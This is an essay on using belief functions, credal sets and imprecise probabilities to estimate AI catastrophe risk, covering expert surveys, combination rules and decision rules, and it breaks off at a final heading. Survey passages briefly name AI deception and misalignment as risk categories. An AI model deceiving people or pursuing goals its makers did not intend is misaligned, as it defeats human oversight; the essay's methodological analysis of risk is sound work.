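# Belief functions and imprecise probabilities for unprecedented AI risks

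## Stating what is known when there is no frequency data

Belief functions and imprecise probabilities are mathematical tools for describing uncertainty without reducing it to one exact probability. Statisticians, philosophers and engineers have used them for decades on problems where evidence is scarce, and a few researchers now propose using them for the risk that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a catastrophe. People who debate that risk usually give single figures, which they call "p(doom)". Such a figure is a sharp credence, meaning a degree of belief expressed as one exact value between 0 and 1. Readers can't tell from the figure how much evidence supports it, since one person may answer 0.1 after long study of good data and another because 0.1 felt about right.

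### Why there is nothing to count

The most familiar way to estimate a probability is to count past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's chance of crashing from past crashes among similar drivers. Statisticians call such a group a reference class. No AI catastrophe has happened, so an analyst who wants to count has to borrow a reference class from elsewhere, and the candidates are poor. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, consider three: animal extinctions, upheavals such as the industrial revolution, and accidents that killed many people. They argue that none of these bears on whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which is what forecasters are mainly unsure about.

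They grant that this is a matter of degree. Choosing a reference class takes judgement even in car insurance, but a different choice there might change the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. The problem is greater for political events. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock has pointed out that a Greek exit from the euro, which had no precedent, still belonged to wider classes such as failed negotiations or withdrawals from international agreements. The problem is greater still for human extinction through AI.

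Good theory can make up for missing cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid strike that ended a civilisation, but astronomers can estimate the chance of one because they have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls as energy rises. Attempts to do something similar for AI start from guesses about how many computations a human brain performs, and they don't address whether people could control the AI.

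That leaves personal judgement, but a forecaster's good record on elections is little evidence of whether their 1% for extinction should have been one in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate the problem with a thought experiment. Forecaster F always knows the true probability of an event. Forecaster G knows it too but never goes below 1%, and so overstates the probability of every event rarer than that, sometimes enormously. If the two forecast different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts before F could be expected to outscore G reliably under the logarithmic scoring rule, a standard measure of accuracy. If they forecast the same events, the difference would show much sooner, but still only after a very large number of forecasts.

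Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not base policy on these numbers, which is more than their argument supports. A government that ignores every estimate still has to decide whether to restrict a technology, and its decision will reflect some view of the danger. They do establish that the evidence is not enough to settle on one number, which is a reason to look for a way to state the evidence without one.

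*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that the problem starts before analysts assign probabilities. In medicine or climate policy, analysts mostly know what can go wrong and lack only the odds. With the most advanced AI, many possible harms have neither happened nor occurred to anyone, so analysts cannot list all the events that need probabilities. The tools below share this problem because each starts from a list of outcomes. An analyst can easily make the list complete by asking a yes-or-no question, such as whether a catastrophe will happen by 2100, but this groups together disasters that have little in common.

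### How far apart the estimates are

Estimates vary widely when there is so little to constrain them. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) starts from a 2024 study by Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and colleagues, which compared a group of sceptics with a group of people concerned about AI. The sceptics put the probability of an existential catastrophe at 0.001, and the concerned group put it 250 times higher, at 0.25. The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics tended to doubt that such arguments were very useful.

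Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held in late 2022, still disagreed widely after months of trying to persuade one another. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median forecaster with a strong record gave 0.38%.

A larger and newer survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), covers milder events. It was a three-round Delphi study, in which 272 experts from 37 countries answered anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and could then revise their own. For each risk within their expertise, out of 24 kinds, they spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for 2025 to 2030. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100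 billion in losses. If organisations and governments carried on as usual, the average probability of catastrophe was 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks. It was highest, at 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports that the researchers warned against combining these figures into one total, because the categories overlap.

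The 95% confidence interval around the 21.5%, from 16.9% to 26.4%, shows how precisely the survey estimates the average, not how widely expert opinion ranges. The average would be the same if every expert answered 21.5% or if about a fifth were almost certain of catastrophe and the rest saw almost no danger. The study reports that its experts disagreed sharply about how much probability to give the worst outcomes, and that they disagreed more about risks with no historical base rate, such as misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend), than about ones like cybercrime. Forecasting tournaments have produced far lower figures for 2030, between 0.01% and 0.35%, partly because the question was about a far worse event, one that kills about 800 million people.

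### Credal sets

Suppose an analyst declines to pick one number. The most direct alternative is to keep every probability function that the evidence does not rule out. The collection is a credal set, and Peter Walley's 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* is the classic treatment of the mathematics. If P is the set and X is a claim, two numbers summarise it:

- lower probability of X = the smallest value that any member of P gives to X
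- upper probability of X = the largest value that any member of P gives to X

Where the set has no smallest or largest member, mathematicians take the limit. The upper probability of X is always 1 minus the lower probability of not-X. In betting terms, the lower probability is the most a person would pay for a ticket worth 1 if X is true, and the upper probability is the least that person would sell one for. Someone with a sharp credence has the same price for buying and selling.

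The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) illustrates this with an urn that the economist Daniel Ellsberg made famous. It holds 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Red has probability 1/3 in every member of the credal set, while the probabilities of blue and yellow each range from 0 to 2/3 across the set. These ranges summarize the credal set but don't fully describe it, because they omit the fact that the probabilities of blue and yellow add up to exactly 2/3 in every member, so a high value for one means a low value for the other.

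### Indeterminate credence

The philosopher Isaac Levi insisted on distinguishing two things that a probability range can mean. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe "between 5 and 10%" may have an exact credence, say 7%, that they can't identify by introspection. Better questions would then narrow the range. Or they may have no exact credence for questions to uncover. Levi reserved the word "indeterminate" for this second state, which he thought was the interesting one. Walley likewise distinguished a correct but unknown probability from real indeterminacy.

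Philosophers disagree about whether an ideally rational person could lack exact credences. Defenders of exact credences hold that only limited computing power and poor self-knowledge keep people from having them, so people should still aim for exactness. Mark Kaplan argued in 1983 that this aim is wrong because a person with an exact credence in every hypothesis is not giving the evidence its due. On that view, more evidence might help an analyst of AI risk reach an exact number, but more brainpower would not.

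### Belief functions and a half-seen die

Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed another approach, which Shafer set out in *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence* (1976). An analyst divides the evidence into shares, called masses, and assigns each to a set of outcomes, rather than asking which probabilities are consistent with the evidence. A share that supports "blue or yellow" without favouring either colour is assigned to the pair. For the urn, the masses are 1/3 on red and 2/3 on {blue, yellow}, with none on blue alone.

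Formally, m assigns to every set of outcomes a number that is at least 0. The empty set gets 0, and all the masses add up to 1. Two quantities follow for any claim A, understood as the set of outcomes that make it true:

- Bel(A) = the sum of m(B) over all sets B that lie wholly inside A
- Pl(A) = the sum of m(B) over all sets B that share at least one outcome with A

Bel(A), the belief in A, is the total mass assigned to propositions that imply A. Pl(A), the plausibility of A, is the total mass assigned to propositions that do not contradict A, and it equals 1 − Bel(not-A). "Belief" here is a technical term for support from evidence, so a person may think a claim quite likely even when its belief is close to zero.

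Lohn's example is a fair six-sided die with three faces hidden. Of the three visible faces, one has a star and two are blank. The possible outcomes are "star" and "no star". The visible star gives "star" a mass of 1/6, and the two blanks give "no star" a mass of 2/6. Each hidden face could be either, so the remaining 3/6 goes to the set that contains both outcomes.

| Set of outcomes | Mass | Belief | Plausibility |
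|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 + 3/6 = 4/6 |
| No star | 2/6 | 2/6 | 2/6 + 3/6 = 5/6 |
| Star or no star | 3/6 | 1 | 1 |

The hidden faces of the same die may carry zero, one, two or three stars, so the chance of rolling a star is 1/6, 2/6, 3/6 or 4/6. Someone unsure which of these holds could reasonably have any credence from 1/6 to 4/6, and this range is the credal set. Its lower end is the belief and its upper end is the plausibility.

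Asked for a single probability, one person might say 1/3, because one of the three visible faces has a star. Another might give each hidden face a 1/2 chance of having a star and answer (1 + 1.5)/6, or 5/12. Both have seen the same faces and reasoned correctly, but they made different assumptions about the hidden ones. Lohn thinks much of the disagreement over p(doom) may come from such assumptions, and wants experts to report their ignorance as a separate quantity alongside the evidence for and against.

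### How the tools fit together

The two descriptions of the die match because every belief function defines a credal set, which contains every probability function that gives each claim a probability at least as high as its belief. An analyst can reach the same set by dividing each mass among the outcomes it covers in every possible way. Manchingal (2025) uses this equivalence in *Epistemic Deep Learning*, a thesis on neural networks that output belief functions, to measure a network's epistemic uncertainty by the width of the corresponding credal set. Lohn cautions that belief and plausibility may no longer be sensible bounds on a probability once an analyst has combined conflicting sources.

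The translation does not always work in the other direction. Take three outcomes a, b and c, and suppose all the evidence shows is that none is more probable than 1/2. That is a perfectly good credal set. Each single outcome has a lower probability of 0, since the other two can take 1/2 each. Each pair has a lower probability of 1/2, since the outcome left out can take at most 1/2. Now look for masses that give these numbers as beliefs. Single outcomes must get 0, so each of the three pairs needs a mass of 1/2. That already makes 3/2, and since all masses must add up to 1, the full set {a, b, c} would need

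m({a, b, c}) = 1 − 3 × 1/2 = −1/2.

No belief function can express this state of knowledge, because it would have to assign a negative share of the evidence, which makes no sense. Credal sets are more general than belief functions.

For a yes-or-no question, belief functions and imprecise probabilities can express the same range. If the lower probability of catastrophe is l and the upper probability is u, a belief function reproduces the range by assigning a mass of l to catastrophe, 1 − u to no catastrophe and u − l to the set containing both outcomes. None of these masses can be negative. Anyone who asks only whether an AI catastrophe will happen by some date can therefore use either theory to state the answer. The theories differ in their rules for combining several sources and learning from new evidence.

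### Who wants which tool, and how wide the range should be

For AI risk, Lohn proposes belief functions, and Anthony DiGiovanni argues for indeterminate credences. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) applies credal sets to regulation. In that paper, the set contains the patterns of test results that break a rule, not opinions about catastrophe.

DiGiovanni's argument, which came up in online discussions of the widely read forecast *AI 2027*, bears most directly on what an analyst should write down. DiGiovanni argues that intuitions are only as reliable as the process that produced them, and that forecasters of advanced AI get very little feedback that could improve theirs. An analyst's range of estimates should therefore widen continuously as events become less precedented. A wide probability distribution does not meet this demand, because DiGiovanni objects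 to naming an exact median year, which a forecaster can do even when very unsure when advanced AI will arrive. Someone who wavers between 40 and 50 for a quantity in a model, with no reason to favour either, should keep the whole range. But someone choosing between 2030 and 2060 as the median arrival date may well have a reason to reject 2060, and should then do so.

One participant replied that forecasters have done reasonably well with increasingly novel events, so novelty alone is no reason to give up medians. DiGiovanni accepted the record but not the extrapolation, because the record shows success up to some degree of precision in some fields and leaves open how much precision carries over to AI. One of the forecast's authors agreed that nobody can determine the quantities precisely but thought the work worthwhile because explicit numbers let readers follow the reasoning. DiGiovanni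 answered that a range would convey the reasoning more honestly.

DiGiovanni seems right that a track record on elections and wars does not justify the same precision about an event with no close precedent, and Narayanan and Kapoor's spectrum of reference classes supports the same conclusion. But this principle only ranks events by how much precision is justified. It does not determine how wide any particular range should be, and DiGiovanni admits to having no exact guidelines. In the die example, the width was the number of hidden faces divided by six, but nobody knows how many possible outcomes to count for an AI risk. An analyst who reports "0.001 to 0.25" has had to choose two exact numbers, whereas a single probability would have required only one.

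Ryan Greenblatt, another participant, worried that a range covering every plausible opinion would stretch nearly from 0 to 1 and be useless. DiGiovanni replied that evidence constrains everyday matters well enough to keep those ranges narrow, which is fair but less reassuring about AI catastrophe. Greenblatt's main objection was that acting on one's best estimates, with allowance for model error and large downsides, should work better in practice than acting on intervals. The philosopher Adam Elga's argument that rational credences must be sharp also depends on how one would act, and assessing either objection requires first settling on a rule for making choices when one has only a range.

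## Turning expert judgements into belief functions and combining them

Any rule for choosing an action takes numbers as input, and for AI catastrophe most of those numbers come from experts. Lohn sets out a way to collect and merge them in the brief quoted above, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published in May 2026. The analyst asks each expert how strong the evidence is that a catastrophe will happen (C) and how strong the evidence is that it will not (N). The remainder, 1 − C − N, is ignorance (I). Lohn writes the three values as a confidence triplet, [C, N, I], so the half-seen die has the triplet [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. The analyst then discounts each triplet for the expert's reliability and combines the results.

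### What a single probability leaves open

Most published estimates are single probabilities, so an analyst may have to reconstruct a triplet from one. Lohn relates the two by the formula p = C/(C + N), which compares the evidence for catastrophe with the evidence against it and leaves out ignorance. The concerned group's estimate of 0.25 therefore fits [0.25, 0.75, 0], which represents no ignorance and a plausibility of 0.25 for catastrophe. It fits [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] equally well, which represents almost no evidence either way and a plausibility of 0.997. An expert who says "probability" but means strength of evidence might intend [0.25, 0, 0.75] instead.

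The concerned and sceptical groups could hold the same belief in catastrophe, despite probabilities that differ 250-fold. The sceptics' triplet might be [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5], which gives a probability of 0.001, and the concerned group's [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998], which gives 0.25. They would then disagree only about the case against catastrophe and about how much they don't know. Lohn thinks the real groups probably did differ in their belief in catastrophe, though nobody asked them the questions that would settle it. The concerned group pointed out that more intelligent species had driven less intelligent ones to extinction, while the sceptics argued that sweeping changes tend to be slow.

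Discounting is just as easy to calculate. An analyst who considers an expert 30% reliable multiplies C and N by 0.3 and moves the rest to ignorance, so [0.2, 0.8, 0] becomes [0.06, 0.24, 0.7]. Justifying the 30% is harder. In Shafer's *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions* (1992), a witness named Betty reports that a tree has fallen on Shafer's car. Witnesses like her have been reliable 90% of the time, so her report gives Shafer a belief of 0.9 that a tree fell. The other 0.1 doesn't count as evidence that the car is fine. Shafer has no statistics on trees and cars, so he uses statistics on witnesses instead. Analysts of AI catastrophe can't make the same substitution, because nobody has a record of how often people who forecast AI catastrophes turn out to be right.

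### Dempster's rule and two witnesses

Lohn borrows the setting for combination from a courtroom. Mrs Peacock, who is 80% reliable, accuses Colonel Mustard. Miss Scarlett, who is 75% reliable, accuses Professor Plum. Only one of the accused did it. If the reliability of one witness has no bearing on that of the other, four cases are possible:

- both witnesses are reliable: 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6
- only Peacock is reliable, so Mustard is guilty: 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2
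- only Scarlett is reliable, so Plum is guilty: 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15
- neither is reliable, so the testimony proves nothing: 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05

The first case cannot happen, since the accusations contradict each other. The 0.6 assigned to it is the conflict, usually written K. Dempster's rule discards it and divides the other numbers by what remains, 1 − K = 0.4. The jury then has a belief of 0.5 that Mustard is guilty and 0.375 that Plum is, with 0.125 of ignorance. Lohn's version of the example stops before this rescaling, at 0.2 for Mustard.

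For two experts on a yes-or-no question, the rule becomes

K = C₁N₂ + N₁C₂

C = (C₁C₂ + C₁I₂ + I₁C₂) / (1 − K)

N = (N₁N₂ + N₁I₂ + I₁N₂) / (1 − K)

I = I₁I₂ / (1 − K)

Ronald Yager's alternative rule uses the same products, but adds K to ignorance instead of doing the division. It would give the jury 0.2 for Mustard, 0.15 for Plum and 0.65 for ignorance.

### Two experts at 15% and 20%

Lohn then considers two hypothetical experts who are 15% and 20% confident that a catastrophe will happen. The analyst has to decide what the remaining 85% and 80% mean.

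| Treatment of the remainder | Expert A | Expert B | Dempster's rule | Yager's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | [0.15, 0, 0.85] | [0.2, 0, 0.8] | [0.32, 0, 0.68] | [0.32, 0, 0.68] |
| No catastrophe | [0.15, 0.85, 0] | [0.2, 0.8, 0] | [0.042, 0.958, 0] | [0.03, 0.68, 0.29] |
| No catastrophe, experts 30% reliable | [0.045, 0.255, 0.7] | [0.06, 0.24, 0.7] | [0.078, 0.419, 0.503] | [0.076, 0.408, 0.516] |

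The belief in catastrophe ranges from 0.03 to 0.32, even though the experts' judgements are the same in every case. In the top row, the experts have some evidence for catastrophe and none against it, so combining their judgements can only raise the belief. In the middle row, most of each expert's evidence is against catastrophe, and combining the two lowers the belief below either expert's own figure. The choice of combination rule matters much less than how the remainder is treated, at least until the experts conflict heavily.

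Lohn explains the middle row by supposing that the experts know everything they need to but the world is still random. That explanation doesn't suit Dempster's rule. If two experts both know that a random process has a 15% chance of ending in catastrophe, their combined answer should be 15%, but Dempster's rule gives 0.0225/(0.0225 + 0.7225), or about 3%. Shafer warns against this use. The rule is for combining separate pieces of evidence about a question, and a second description of the random process that decides the answer doesn't count as one.

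### Getting back to one probability

An analyst may want to convert a triplet into a single probability, perhaps to compare it with other forecasts. One way is Lohn's C/(C + N). Another is to split the ignorance equally between the two outcomes. The general version of this is the "pignistic" probability, which *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models* (Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) describes as the centre of mass of a credal set. A third is to divide the plausibility of catastrophe by the sum of both outcomes' plausibilities, which gives the same result as using Dempster's rule to combine the triplet with a 50–50 starting probability.

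| Triplet | C/(C + N) | Equal split of ignorance | Normalised plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| The die: [1/6, 2/6, 3/6] | 1/3 | 5/12 | 4/9 |
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.25 | 0.499 | 0.499 |
| [0.15, 0, 0.85] | 1 | 0.575 | 0.541 |

The bottom row shows a serious problem with Lohn's formula. If an expert has a little evidence for catastrophe, none against it and a great deal of ignorance, the formula gives catastrophe a probability of 1. The formula also cancels any discount, because multiplying C and N by the same factor leaves their ratio unchanged. An expert's judgement therefore yields the same probability whether the analyst trusts the expert 1% or completely.

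Lohn adds in a note that ignorance is effectively a uniform prior, a starting probability of 0.5, but the formula doesn't behave that way. With 0.996 of ignorance, a uniform prior should leave the answer very close to 0.5, as both of the other methods do.

The results of those methods depend on how the analyst lists the outcomes. If the list is "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", total ignorance becomes a probability of 1/2 for catastrophe. If the analyst splits catastrophe into catastrophe through misuse and catastrophe through loss of control, the probability becomes 2/3, although nobody has learned anything. It seems better to report the triplet, convert it only when someone needs a single number, and state the method used.

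### Experts who read the same papers

Dempster's rule multiplies the masses from different sources, which is valid only when the sources are independent. If ten experts each assign 0.15 to catastrophe, 0 to no catastrophe and 0.85 to ignorance, the combined ignorance is 0.85 to the tenth power, or about 0.20, and the belief in catastrophe is 0.80. But if all ten formed their view from the same few papers, there is only one body of evidence, and the belief should stay near 0.15. Such dependence is normal in AI risk, because researchers read one another's work. If the analyst instead treated each expert's 0.85 as evidence against catastrophe, the combined belief in catastrophe would be about three in a hundred million.

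In *Combining Belief Functions Issued from Dependent Sources*, Cattaneo suggests an alternative for sources that may not be independent. Among the combinations that a generalised Dempster's rule allows, the analyst looks for those with the least conflict, then chooses the least specific of these, meaning the one that commits to as little as possible.

Lohn's remedy is logarithmic pooling. The analyst raises each expert's masses to a power, multiplies the results and rescales them to sum to 1. The powers also add up to 1, so two equally weighted experts each get a power of 1/2. For [0.045, 0.255, 0.7] and [0.06, 0.24, 0.7], the mass for catastrophe is the square root of 0.045 × 0.06, or 0.052, and the pooled triplet is [0.052, 0.248, 0.7]. When ten experts give the same triplet, pooling returns that triplet, which is the right answer if they share all their evidence.

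However, zeros can distort the pooled result. If one expert gives [0.15, 0, 0.85] and another gives [0.2, 0.8, 0], every product except the one for catastrophe is zero, and rescaling gives [1, 0, 0]. The pooled belief in catastrophe is then 1, although neither expert put it above 0.2. An analyst who pools triplets this way has to keep zeros out of them.

Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling partly for a property called external Bayesianity. This property means that when new evidence arrives that all the experts interpret alike, the analyst gets the same answer by pooling their probabilities and then updating as by updating each expert's probability and then pooling. Lohn wrongly describes it as meaning that the order of combining experts doesn't matter. Suppose two experts give probabilities of 0.2 and 0.5, which are odds of 1:4 and 1:1, and the new evidence multiplies the odds by 4. Pooling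 first gives odds of 1:2, which become 2:1 after updating. Updating first gives 1:1 and 4:1, which also pool to 2:1, a probability of 0.67. Simple averaging gives 0.68 if the analyst pools first and 0.65 if the analyst updates first.

Averaging passes the test that Lohn says it fails. Averaging A with B and then with C gives A/4 + B/4 + C/2, and so does averaging A with C, averaging B with C, and then averaging the two results. Unlike pairwise averaging and Yager's rule, Dempster's rule gives the same result whatever order the experts are combined in. Under Yager's rule, if a third expert at [0.15, 0.85, 0] joins the two in the middle row of the table above, belief in catastrophe is 0.048 when this expert is added last and 0.056 when the 20% expert is.

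### Near-total conflict

Zadeh (1986), in *A simple view of the Dempster-Shafer theory of evidence*, made the best-known objection to discarding conflict. In the standard version of his example, one doctor gives a patient a 99% chance of meningitis and a 1% chance of a brain tumour. A second doctor gives a 99% chance of concussion and a 1% chance of a tumour. Their diagnoses overlap only on the tumour, where the product of their probabilities is 0.0001, so the conflict is 0.9999. Dempster's rule discards the conflict by dividing 0.0001 by 1 − 0.9999, which gives a belief of 1 in the tumour, even though both doctors thought it very unlikely.

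The result follows if both doctors are infallible, because each has completely ruled out the other's main diagnosis. But nobody would believe that two doctors who disagree so badly are both infallible, and even a small discount changes the outcome. If each is 90% reliable, belief in a tumour falls to 0.01, meningitis and concussion get 0.47 each, and the remaining 0.05 is assigned to ignorance. Yager's rule, applied to the original numbers, assigns 0.0001 to a tumour and the rest to ignorance.

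A milder version of this problem affects the AI question. Suppose one expert reports [0.99, 0.01, 0] and another reports [0.01, 0.99, 0]. Dempster's rule combines them into [0.5, 0.5, 0], the same result it would give for two experts who agreed that the chances were even. The conflict between the experts, K, was 0.98, but the combined result doesn't show it and assigns no mass to ignorance. An analyst who uses the rule to combine the judgements of sceptics and worriers should report K alongside the result.

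### Whether belief is the right thing to measure

The computer scientist Judea Pearl objected to what belief functions measure as well as to the arithmetic. In *Reasoning with Belief Functions* (Pearl, 1990), belief in a claim is the probability that the evidence proves it, which can be very different from the probability that the claim is true. Someone repairing a circuit wants to know how likely a component is to be faulty. The probability that the evidence leaves no other explanation is less useful and could lead them to replace the wrong parts.

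In Pearl's example, Mary has made either a ham or a turkey sandwich, and Peter will guess which by tossing a fair coin. Paul wins $1,000 if the guess is right, so Paul's chance of winning is 1/2. But while the filling is unknown, neither heads nor tails would prove that Paul has won, so the belief in winning is 0. Once Paul learns the filling, whichever it is, the belief rises to 1/2, because one side of the coin now guarantees the money. Anyone who acted on these beliefs would pay to learn the filling, even though knowing it leaves the chance of winning at 1/2.

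Shafer replied that Pearl takes the probability of truth for granted, whereas people turn to belief functions because they sometimes cannot construct a convincing one. He also denied that belief must lie between the values it would take after either answer, since the case for that requirement comes from ordinary probability, and sets of probabilities violate it too. His reply is good for Betty and the tree but weaker for Paul, who has a good probability and should use it. For AI catastrophe, the probability is missing, as Shafer's argument requires, but a government still cares whether the catastrophe will happen, and belief doesn't measure how likely that is.

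Pearl did see a use for belief functions in summarising evidence. A person who is "only 20% sure" of something usually means to raise the listener's confidence in it, and assigning a mass of 0.2 to the claim and the rest to ignorance captures this well. Lohn quotes Pearl's praise for the "rich language" that belief functions offer. But Pearl adds in the next sentence of the abstract that the available methods for turning that evidence into a basis for decisions cannot use this richness, and that simpler likelihood-based methods compete with them.

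In the simpler method, assigning a mass of p to a claim and the rest to ignorance multiplies the odds of the claim by 1/(1 − p). The ten experts' combined belief of 0.80 therefore multiplies the odds of catastrophe by about 5. A reader who began at 50% should move to 84%, and one who began at 1% should move to only 5%, even if the experts were fully independent. The second reader would greatly overestimate the risk by mistaking a belief of 0.80 for an 80% chance, which is easy to do.

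Joseph Halpern and Ronald Fagin traced such confusions to two incompatible readings of belief functions, which also appear in their *A New Approach to Updating Beliefs* (written around 1990, posted online in 2013). In the first reading, a belief is a generalised probability, a lower bound on how likely a claim is, and it makes sense to update it when new information arrives. In the second, a belief is the weight of some evidence, which changes one probability into another, and it makes sense to combine it with other evidence by Dempster's rule. Problems arise when people use Dempster's rule to combine beliefs of the first kind.

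Lohn's middle row does this if the experts' 15% and 20% are overall opinions, which already include a starting point. If both experts started at 1% and independent evidence raised one to 15% and the other to 20%, each has found strong evidence for catastrophe, and Bayes' rule gives a combined probability of 81%. Dempster's rule gives 4%, because it treats any figure under 50% as evidence against catastrophe. This is a strong reason to ask experts Lohn's two questions directly, and a reason not to build triplets from published p(doom) figures.

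### What Lohn concedes

Lohn considers the strange and varied results that the combination rules can give an important shortcoming, and does not claim that the judgements going into them are more accurate than probabilities. They might be less accurate, since analysts have had far more practice at estimating probabilities, or more accurate if an expert's reliability is easier to judge than the expert's claim. No data exist to settle this, and Lohn had not seen belief and plausibility explored for AI risk before. The brief does cite a 2025 paper in *Risk Analysis* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, who ran the earlier studies of AI forecasters, and reports that they now want more weight on alternative frameworks, including belief and plausibility.

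Lohn argues mainly that the triplets communicate better and that high plausibilities may prompt governments to act more aggressively. The first claim is reasonable, because a policymaker would learn something from knowing whether an expert's 0.25 was closer to [0.25, 0.75, 0] or to [0.001, 0.003, 0.996]. The second is more worrying, because someone who knows nothing about a danger has the triplet [0, 0, 1] and must call it fully plausible, whatever the danger is.

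## Choosing an action when the probabilities are a range

A government deciding whether to back a pause in AI development has to choose even if it has no single probability to use. If it had one, it could choose the option with the highest expected value, the average of the possible results weighted by their probabilities. A range of probabilities gives each option a range of expected values, and these ranges can overlap. Theorists have proposed several rules for such cases, which can lead to different choices from the same evidence.

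### One decision under four rules

Suppose an official's credence p that a pause would lower the risk from AI ranges from 0.45 to 0.65. Backing the right side is worth 1, backing the wrong side is worth −1, and doing nothing is worth −0.01. Supporting a pause then has an expected value of 2p − 1, and opposing it has an expected value of 1 − 2p.

| Option | Lowest expected value | Highest expected value | Expected value at the midpoint, p = 0.55 |
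|---|---|---|---|
| Support the pause | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Oppose the pause | −0.3 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Do nothing | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

- Maximality permits an option unless some other option has a higher expected value under every probability in the set. Support beats doing nothing only if p is above 0.495, and opposition beats it only if p is below 0.505, so maximality permits all three options.
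- E-admissibility permits only options that are best under at least one probability in the set. It permits support and opposition. Doing nothing is never best, because one side or the other is always worth at least 0.
- Maximin expected utility picks the option whose lowest expected value is highest, which is doing nothing.
- The midpoint rule treats the range as if it were the single number in its middle, and picks support.

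Maximin therefore picks the one option that E-admissibility rules out. This changes if the official can toss a fair coin and support the pause on heads and oppose it on tails. The toss has an expected value of 0 whatever p is, so it always beats doing nothing. Maximality then rules out doing nothing, and maximin picks the toss. But if the coin lands on heads, for example, the lowest expected value of support is again −0.1, so maximin again favours doing nothing, and an official who follows it would want to ignore the result of the toss.

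Even a wide range of probabilities sometimes determines the choice. Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit and would certainly prevent an AI catastrophe, whose probability without the precaution ranges from the sceptics' 0.001 to the concerned group's 0.25. All four rules require the precaution if the loss from the catastrophe would exceed 1,000 units, and all four forbid it if the loss would be less than 4. Between those figures, maximality and E-admissibility permit either choice, maximin requires the precaution, and the midpoint rule requires it only if the loss exceeds about 8. If nothing is known about a danger, the range is 0 to 1, and maximin becomes very demanding, because it requires any precaution that costs less than the loss it would prevent, even with no evidence about how likely that loss is.

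### Elga's two bets

The philosopher Adam Elga argued that no rule for acting on a range is acceptable, and concluded that perfectly rational people have sharp credences. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, imagines offering someone two bets on a claim H, one straight after the other:

- Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 otherwise.
- Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 otherwise.

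The person knows about both bets in advance, cares only about money, values every dollar equally and will not change their opinion of H between the bets. Accepting both bets guarantees a gain of $5, while refusing both gains nothing. Elga's main premise is that no rational person would refuse both. Accepting only one can be rational, since someone almost certain of H would want Bet B alone.

Nobody with a sharp credence x in H would refuse both bets, because at least one has a positive expected value whatever x is. Bet A has an expected value of 15 − 25x, which is positive if x is below 0.6, and Bet B has an expected value of 25x − 10, which is positive if x is above 0.4. If the person's credence instead ranges from 0.1 to 0.8, the expected value of Bet A runs from −5 to 12.5, and that of Bet B from −7.5 to 10. When the bets are considered one at a time, E-admissibility and maximality permit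 refusing each, so the person may refuse both.

Isaac Levi saw this consequence and accepted it. He thought that a rational person need not judge both bets by the same probability, and that requiring it would make people's judgements too rigid over time. This view rejects Elga's main premise, but it allows a person to pass up a sure $5. Elga admits to having no further argument for the premise and asks readers to imagine the case vividly. Even so, it is hard to see how a person who knew about both bets from the start could defend refusing both.

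A defender of ranges could instead look for a rule that forbids refusing both bets. The midpoint rule does this by treating the range from 0.1 to 0.8 as 0.45, so a ticket that pays $100 if H is true is worth exactly $45. Elga finds it strange that evidence too unspecific to support an exact probability should support an exact price.

Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, adds that the midpoint rule has more serious problems than the original paper claimed. The philosopher Sarah Moss had shown that it can lead to bets that no rational person with sharp credences would make. For example, three outcomes, exactly one of which will happen, might each have a probability between 0.2 and 0.6. The midpoint is 0.4, so someone following the rule would pay 40 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if a given outcome happens. Buying a ticket for each outcome would cost $1.20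 for a certain return of $1.

Elga considers three subtler proposals. The first is that acting narrows a person's credences. Refusing Bet A would shrink the range to between 0.6 and 0.8, which would make Bet B attractive. Elga objects that people would have to change their opinions without new evidence. Someone unsure about the weather would have to become confident of rain when they put on a poncho, or confident of a dry day if they put on a suede jacket instead.

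The other two proposals leave credences unchanged. One requires a person who refuses Bet A to plan to accept Bet B and to follow that plan. The other says that each refusal is rational but the sequence of two refusals is not. Elga answers both with the case of Sally, who cares only about money and has a very wide range of credences about rain. In one situation, she has refused Bet A and is now considering Bet B. In the other, nobody offered her Bet A. Her beliefs and what she stands to win or lose are the same in both situations, so Elga concludes that rationality cannot require her to accept Bet B in one and let her refuse it in the other. He also finds a bare rule against breaking plans implausible.

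This argument assumes that what Sally should do now depends only on what lies ahead. Resolute choice theorists deny this because people who keep to their plans sometimes get more of what they want. Sally would never miss the $5 if she kept to her plan. That gives her a better reason to keep to it than anyone has to follow a rule about mirrors.

### Looking ahead to the second bet

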